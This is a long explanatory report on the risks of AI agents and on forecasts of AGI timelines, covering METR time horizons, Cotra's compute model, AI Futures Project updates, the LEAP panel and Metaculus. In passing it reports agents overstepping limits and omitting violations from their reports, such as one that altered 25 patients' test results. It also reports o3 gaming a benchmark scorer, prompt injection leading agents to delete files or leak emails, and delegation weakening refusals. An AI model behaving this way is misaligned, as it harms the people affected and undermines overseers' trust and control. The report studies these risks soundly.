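Agents that each behave acceptably can still produce a bad result together. Chan and colleagues give the example of a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. No single rent recommendation would have looked disastrous. The algorithm was far simpler than a modern agent, so the problem isn't new, but agents could bring it to many more markets and act faster than a landlord could.

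Dividing a task among agents can also weaken refusals. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) first gave 49 hazardous tasks to six models working alone. Claude, the most cautious, refused 29, and every model complied fully with at least 14% of the tasks. The study reports that delegation among several agents increases the risk further. This may be because an agent given only a small part of a harmful task has less reason for suspicion.

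Agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses, so one trick might fool a thousand copies of an agent at once, which would not happen with a thousand human clerks. In the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same company.

### Harms that need no agent

Some of the most serious harms from AI require no tools. A chat assistant can talk someone into a false belief or a bad investment, encourage them to stop taking a medicine, or become their only companion. Human approval gives little protection against these harms because it depends on the person recognising a mistake, and someone who asks for medical advice usually can't. In cases of persuasion and emotional dependence, the system affects the judgement the user would need to recognise one.

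Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post on a website, are older evidence of this. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, rates them high on goal-directedness but low to moderate on autonomy, because they act only when a user opens the site. He argues that they can still contribute to digital addiction, partly because people don't notice that the system is pursuing a goal of its own. Scientific American describes a far worse case in Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms promoted hateful posts about the Rohingya minority because such posts kept users engaged. By choosing which posts to show, the algorithms helped to fuel an ethnic cleansing campaign that killed thousands of people.

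Around the start of 2025, agents mostly did routine work such as writing code or filing expense reports, according to Scientific American. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations said they were experimenting with agents, but this could include organisations where only one team was using a trial account.

Better data on supervision is scarce. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), 32 of 33 respondents at one software organisation said that their agent could edit files, run commands or submit changes for review. The survey did not establish how closely anyone watched the agents. *Loop Engineering* (2026) studied automated agents in public software projects and found that they mainly reviewed proposed changes and did maintenance. Both are narrow jobs, and programmers can usually reverse a bad change.

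*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined published designs for agents that run repeatedly without step-by-step prompting. Only 36% included human approval, but those were mostly the designs in which the agent could delete things, spend money, change a live system or contact outsiders, where approval does the most good. The study didn't measure actual use, though, and someone in a hurry can switch off an approval step. The evidence that most agents had narrow jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that people supervised them.

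### Which risks are new

Ordinary software has long acted without asking for approval, but its programmer decided in advance what it would do, such as sending invoice reminders every Monday. A chat assistant can come up with a plan that nobody foresaw, but a person has to carry it out. An agent can come up with such a plan and carry it out without approval. So can a human employee, but employers rely on contracts, supervision and the threat of dismissal to prevent abuses, and the threat of dismissal does not deter software.

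The clearest new risk is that an agent may find its own way around a limit. The agent in the medical trial scenario needed only one command to change 25 patients' test results. A chat assistant might suggest the change, but a member of staff would have to make it, and many would refuse.

Prompt injection was already a risk with chat assistants, but it can do more harm with agents. A chat assistant that summarises a web page can follow instructions hidden in the page and give its user a false summary. An agent that follows such instructions can delete a file or forward private emails, and the user may never find out.

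Wrong actions, excessive access and accumulating errors are mostly larger versions of familiar problems. Companies already limit what new employees and new programs can do, keep backups and require a second signature for large payments. These precautions work for agents too, as long as the agents can't get around them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies 695 documented incidents, similarly uses cases with little autonomy as a baseline and examines how the same failure changes when people delegate more of the work.

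The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fears something much worse, told Scientific American that there is "a really clear path" from agents that plan well to a loss of human control. None of the experiments described here tested whether people could still stop an agent that resisted them. But they show that some agents knowingly break rules to finish a job and that some leave the violations out of their reports, both of which would make control harder. How much this matters depends largely on how long an agent can work before somebody checks. An agent that stops after ten minutes leaves little to inspect, but one that works alone for a week could make thousands of changes that later work may depend on.

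## Forecasts from computing power and task length, 2020 to 2026

Some forecasters extend measured trends into the future instead of asking people when they expect human-level AI. These trends include the computing power companies use to train models and the length of the tasks agents can finish alone. Forecasters still need judgement, mostly to decide which point on a trend counts as human-level AI.

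### Cotra's estimate from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method compares two quantities that change every year:

P(affordable in year *t*) = P(calculations needed in year *t* ≤ largest budget in year *t* × calculations per dollar in year *t*)

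Nobody knew how many calculations the training would need, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. A human brain does very roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and a person lives through about 10⁹ seconds by their early thirties, which gives 10²⁴ calculations for one upbringing. The nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors did about 10⁴¹ calculations in total. Cotra gave most weight to numbers in between. To get these, she imagined a neural network that does about as many calculations per second as a brain and estimated how much training data it would need. She then assumed that better algorithms would keep reducing the calculations needed, that chips would get cheaper and that budgets would grow. Her median forecast was about 2050.

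A range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ calculations leaves the date less uncertain than one might think. Suppose that better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets each double effective computing power every two and a half years. Together they give 1.2 doublings a year, so needing 1,000 times more calculations (about ten doublings) delays the date by only about eight years. Budgets can't double forever, though, and once they stop growing, the same factor of 1,000 adds more than twelve years.

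In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She now set the threshold at AI that could automate AI research, reasoning that this would soon lead to the other capabilities she had required. She had also become more optimistic that companies could train such a system on short tasks, which takes far less computing power. She later joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that software forecasts she had made on 14 January felt "much too conservative" a month later.

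According to Sarma and colleagues, models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s. They think trends in computing have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. But they want outsiders to scrutinize the models' assumptions as closely as they would a climate model's, which hardly anyone does.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 shorter tasks of their own. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the short tasks as fragments of a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. RE-Bench gives an expert eight hours to make progress on a problem.

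The team then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success on a task that takes people time *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

The probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The other number, *b*, sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. A model with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours, and it may finish in one. An employer can therefore use the horizon to estimate how much human work the result might represent, but not how long an agent will run unattended.

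METR first estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The models were the same, so these changes came from how METR tested them, not from progress in AI. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

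| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values date from January 2026, and a later METR correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because so few of these tasks are that long.

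METR published a harder set of tests in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

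### Extending the trend to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from 16 hours, the horizon has to double 3.4 times:

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4

Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time needed, and so a date. The table uses three doubling times: 89 days, from METR's newer suite; four months, which several forecasters now prefer; and the original seven months. It then repeats the four-month case starting from each end of the Mythos Preview interval.

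| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Time per doubling | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 89 days | about January 2027 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 4 months | spring 2027 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 7 months | early 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 4 months | August 2027 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 4 months | September 2026 |

Uncertainty about a single measurement therefore moves the date by eleven months, nearly as much as the choice between the fastest and slowest trends. If the true horizon was 55 hours, AI passed the one-month mark before any test could detect it.

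The human timings add more uncertainty. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, even when only a few tried. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting the people who failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that factor equals almost five months of progress.

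If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without METR's data.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the growth after GPT-4 look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the latest growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch. Task length then rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in a year, doubling every three months or slightly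 more.

That pace might not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with answers that software can check. Companies spent little on this before 2024, then rapidly raised their spending towards what they spend on ordinary training. Once the two are level, the trend should return to its old slope, less than a year ahead of where the old trend would have been. *METR time horizons* likewise predicts that growth of about tenfold a year will slow in 2026 or 2027. The explanation is plausible, but METR's old suite can't show whether the slowdown has begun, and METR's November results show no sign of one on tasks that are easy to check.

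### Why a month of software work is not AGI

METR's tasks are almost all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal and a way to score the result, and none requires persuading a colleague or working out what a customer really wants. A model could complete a month of such work and still be far from HLMI, which covers every task.

The horizon varies widely even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher than METR's on tasks that take little effort and few resources to check. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would be 240 hours, well over a working month. So the horizon may have exceeded one month on some software tasks in early 2026, even though AI plainly could not do most jobs.

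Models do worse when the work needs judgement. METR asked some models to design new AI tests for its researchers to use. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that people had misread METR's study as a forecast of AGI within five years, and that the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. It was right that the study provides little evidence about AGI, but its second claim is less convincing now because it relied on the slower trend.

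### What a 50% success rate hides

An employee who failed half the time would not keep the job. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon. One can guess it from the 50% horizon by supposing that an agent fails at a constant rate, as in the earlier arithmetic of compounding errors. If *T*₅₀ and *T*₈₀ are the two horizons, then

*T*₈₀ / *T*₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes on the original suite, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). If its failure rate were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but The Decoder reported that METR measured 27 minutes.

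The model was therefore less reliable on fairly short tasks than its headline number would imply, and more reliable on long ones. Length only partly determined how hard a task was for the model, since a half-hour task could include something it couldn't do and a five-hour task might consist of many easy steps. Giving an agent shorter tasks is not enough to eliminate its failures.

The gap seems to be much larger in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for research tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times higher. Some of this difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an insider can be up to ten times faster. Correcting fully for that would leave a gap of three or four times. Redwood Research estimates a factor of two or three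 at the 50% level.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates behind much of this argument:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But it suggests that Naam can see slow progress in the same workplace where others see fast progress because agents are getting better at tasks they used to fail most of the time, without becoming dependable at many tasks.

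Success also varied by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Few long tasks and models that cheat

When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the range that determined the model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one or two extra successes on those tasks could raise a model's horizon a lot. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do for commercial reasons. A company could raise its model's horizon by buying more practice problems of the same type, even if the model got no better at anything else.

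METR has since added more long tasks twice, which addresses the complaint that there were too few, but not the one about training. A doubling time that holds across many models and several companies is hard to explain by luck on 14 tasks, but the trend could still be limited to the kinds of tasks companies train for.

Some models also cheat. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on the RE-Bench tasks, in one case by finding the answer that the scorer had already computed. METR can count detected cheating as failure, but this makes a model's horizon too low if the model could have done the task honestly. Undetected cheating makes the horizon too high. The more models cheat, the more their measured horizons depend on how the tester counts cheating.

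### From task length to an automated coder

Forecasters who rely on the time horizon know that coding is only one kind of work, but they think automating AI research is enough, because the resulting systems could then learn everything else. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, tells a story in which AI agents take over coding and then research at a fictional company. By the end of 2027, there is a superintelligence that doesn't share human goals. The numerical forecasts are in the appendices, as AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains. Events in the story happen earlier than in its authors' own median forecasts, so 2027 was not quite their prediction.

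Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. The first is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather keep the AIs that do its research than a team of the best human researchers. The third is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work.

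Using METR's trend to forecast when the automated coder will arrive requires assumptions about how long its time horizon must be and whether the doublings will speed up. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he requires from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each assumption changes the forecast. It starts in March 2026 with the 80% horizon of 4 hours that Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview.

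| 80% horizon required | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | March 2029 | April 2028 |
| 3 working years (6,000 hours) | September 2029 | June 2028 |

Kokotajlo's huge change to the requirement moves the date by six months at most, while making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before moves it by about a year or more. With shrinking doubling times, the total time cannot exceed 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so every horizon, however long, arrives by July 2029. That limit is not a literal forecast. Forecasters can't distinguish a steady trend from one that is slowly speeding up using the last few months of data, so they have to rely on their own judgment.

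The group accepts this, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists the disagreement over shrinking doublings as one of two huge weaknesses in the method. The other is that an automated coder may not correspond to any finite horizon. In August 2026, the group added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up engineers), and it prefers coding uplift.

The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions:

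| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2027, in the story |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 in the model; late 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 for Kokotajlo; about 2030 for Eli Lifland |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 for the whole team |

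The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reports the model's December 2025 forecast in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, along with a central date of July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says instead that the dates moved mainly because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, evidence about this speedup brought the dates forward again.

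*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the November update, is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress take months. The team gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The biggest reason for the change in the team's forecasts was a report from METR on research at Anthropic.

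### The dispute over AI speeding up AI research

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw internal data on models the company had not released. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

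METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included every company's models, it got 1.4.

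Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025, the period it used for comparison, may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on other things, such as staff and experiments.

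Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publicly that this evidence was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Sarma and colleagues had called for forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies they make forecasts about. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided which evidence readers could see.

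Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, but they don't contradict a doubling. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

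If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole gets done about twice as fast, and the remaining 45% takes up most of the time. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions at Anthropic is spent waiting for a person. They expect companies to hand these remaining steps to AI too, since keeping people in them now delays the work more.

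Lifland and colleagues turned METR's figures into an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to so much by November 2026. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
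| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra speed each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these five pieces of evidence is weaker support than it looks, because they all draw on METR's estimate or on data about work at AI companies, much of it from Anthropic. If METR's comparison period was too slow, several of the dates are too early. The February date is the least convincing, because it comes from the rare simulations in which a model that had just failed badly was right. The team can't yet explain the failure, and says it published quickly because the matter was urgent.

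Sceptics can also accept that AI has doubled the pace but deny that the pace will keep rising. Each further improvement may need more research as the easy ones run out, and AI's growing help might only offset that, keeping the pace at about double. A milestone six years away at the old pace would then be three years away, which is much sooner but not an explosion. METR saw no sign of major obstacles in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion. The straight-line forecast in the table answers the sceptics better, because it assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027.

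That forecast depends instead on research judgement, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI typically had the judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. Ten days after the update, METR reported that AI had not designed a single useful evaluation. METR had tested public models, and Anthropic's internal models may be better, but this is the most direct evidence about AI's research judgement, and it supports later dates.

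In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people are overreacting to one report. That seems about right, because the report is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research noticeably, but weaker evidence that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in any particular year. The speed-up surprised well-informed people. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

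Sarma and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to prepare for several possible futures, and identifying concrete signs that should make people reconsider. Their signs include AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, and AI that has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, and that AI did at least large chunks of the work, under close human direction, in more than 90%. Whether the second sign has already appeared depends on whether doing large chunks of the work under close human direction counts as substantial automation.

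## Expert panels, forecasting platforms and company leaders, 2025 and 2026

In spring 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put AGI in 2050. Six months later the AI Futures team estimated at least a 35% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The two thresholds are too similar for their definitions to explain a gap this large.

### Who is on the panel

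The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey that asks the same people new questions every month. According to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), hardly anyone had systematically recorded what experts and the public believe about AI, despite the many conflicting claims about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists, and more than half were economists or think-tank staff. AI Impacts, by contrast, surveys only people who have published AI research.

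The superforecasters proved their accuracy on geopolitical questions and may not know much about AI. The public members are mostly people who were especially active in earlier studies. The institute reweights their answers to match the American population, which can correct for differences in age or income but can't correct for an unusual interest in surveys.

Panel members seem to change their minds slowly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI will be in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

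### When a majority will agree that AGI exists

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The experts' median year for this was 2050 assuming it happens, and about 2057 without that assumption. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The superforecasters' year would also be later without the condition, but it can't be calculated because the Forecasting Research Institute published only their median, not the full distribution. The institute uses two definitions of AGI and explicitly ties the 80% and 2050 figures to the one based on outperforming a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, so that definition is the safer one to quote with them.

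The 80% and the 2050 come from separate questions, and perhaps nobody on the panel gave both answers. Three invented experts show how this can happen:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it comes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2070 |
| B | 80% | 2035 |
| C | 40% | 2050 |

The medians are 80% and 2050, although B expects AGI in 2035 and C doubts that it will come this century.

The question is also about when panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after it does. Some economists on the panel might not agree until AI visibly changes the economy. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 could therefore reasonably answer 2040.

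LEAP also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and how long the 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If we place each group's date in the middle of the year it named, the two answers imply these doubling times:

| Group | Horizon expected at end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Doubling time to end of 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
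|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | nearly 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | more than 7 years |

Taken together, the medians imply that progress would continue at METR's original pace for eight months and then slow abruptly. It seems likely that most panellists answered each question separately and never checked what the two answers implied together, though some may have had a reason to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips. Three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes only 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at seven months per doubling.

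The public expects this milestone seven years later than the experts do. In the 2018 American poll, the public gave a much earlier date than the experts. This reversal may be partly because LEAP's public members are not typical Americans, but the question probably matters too. It specifies a kind of task and gives the current score, so respondents are less likely to rely on a vague sense that clever machines are nearly here.

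Two later waves, between May and July 2026, gave no new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Multiplying the two answers gives a chance by 2035 of about 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. Both groups thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes.

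The next wave suggests that LEAP's experts also expect less from powerful AI than the AI Futures team does. They considered a scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies in this scenario to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert gave growth of at least 10% only a one-in-ten chance. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion would find these numbers far too low.

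The institute's short posts can leave out a lot. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the full report on the fifth wave "tells a very different story from the summary" about AI overtaking the best human forecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but its criticism is a good reason to check the full reports.

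### A share reported as a probability

LEAP's first report, in November 2025, misstated what its panellists had predicted. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute announced the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the probability of rapid progress.

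An expected share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain how AI will look in 2030 might answer 30% because they think it will fall between two descriptions and 30% of the panel will call it rapid. Someone else might see a 30% chance of AI so powerful that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. This person might also answer 30%, the average share, or zero, the most likely share.

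The conversion depends on how well the panel would recognise rapid progress. If *a* is the share who would choose "rapid" when progress really had been rapid, and *b* is the share who would choose it anyway, then

expected share = P(rapid) × *a* + (1 − P(rapid)) × *b*.

If *a* is 80% and *b* is 10%, an expected share of 23% implies a 19% chance of rapid progress. If the panel is more confused, with *a* at 60% and *b* at 20%, the same 23% implies a chance of less than 8%. Nobody asked the panellists for *a* or *b*, so we can't recover the probability from their answers.

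The Forecasting Research Institute at first defended its wording, because surveys sometimes use a group's predicted opinion as a stand-in for the truth. By early December it had accepted the criticism and corrected both the report and the announcement. It now writes that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match.

Critics also objected that even the slowest scenario assumed fast progress. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots make coffee in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress still had to choose one of the same three scenarios. The survey team replied that it had asked only for the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That is a fair defence of the question, but calling this much progress "slow" may have led people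 to treat it as the least they should expect.

The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't repeat the mistake. Respondents estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, which is a yes-or-no outcome.

### Metaculus and a date that moves away

On Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast and revise it at any time. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* covers the easier of the site's two AGI milestones. A single system must pass a Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

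The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly across a wide range of academic subjects and solve interview-level programming problems.

Neither question is about whether AI can do people's jobs. One system must pass every test, so the date depends on when it passes the hardest one. Once a system can pass the exams, for example, getting better at them doesn't bring the date forward, because it still needs a robot for the model car. Somebody also has to run the tests, and AI companies have little commercial reason to arrange a two-hour Turing test or to limit a model's practice at a game from 1984.

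The median for the harder question has moved only slightly:

| Date of reading | Median for the first general AI system |
|---|---|
| About the end of October 2025 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 |

The spring readings come from copies of the Metaculus question page made in February and March, and the last reading comes from the site's own list of questions. In October 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by October 2028 and a 75% chance by June 2045. A shift of eight months is small compared with that range of almost 17 years.

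The median for the easier question has moved later. At some point before September 2025 it was 11 December 2026, with a 25% chance by 10 September 2025 and a 75% chance by 5 October 2029. By 26 July 2026 the median was 23 August 2028. Despite the later median, the forecasters had probably become slightly more optimistic about AI.

When a date passes without the event, forecasters have to spread the probability they gave that date over later ones. A straight line between the old published points gives a 42% chance that the event would have happened by 26 July 2026. It had not, and that alone would have moved the median to the date when the old curve reached 71% (the 42% plus half of the remaining 58%), which was about May 2029. The median moved only to August 2028, so something else, most likely the progress of the models, had brought it forward by about nine months.

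Betting sites also report dates, but these are not comparable. Manifold's market of the same name copies the harder Metaculus question and at one point gave 2036 as the expected year. That year is a mean, and a small chance of a very late date makes the mean later than the median.

All of these readings are older than METR's November report on Anthropic, which led several other forecasters to choose earlier dates.

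### What company leaders forecast

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, moved his date forward considerably within a year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives his forecasts in order:

| When he spoke | Forecast | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years away | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or earlier |
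| October 2026 | Two to three years away | 2028 or 2029 |

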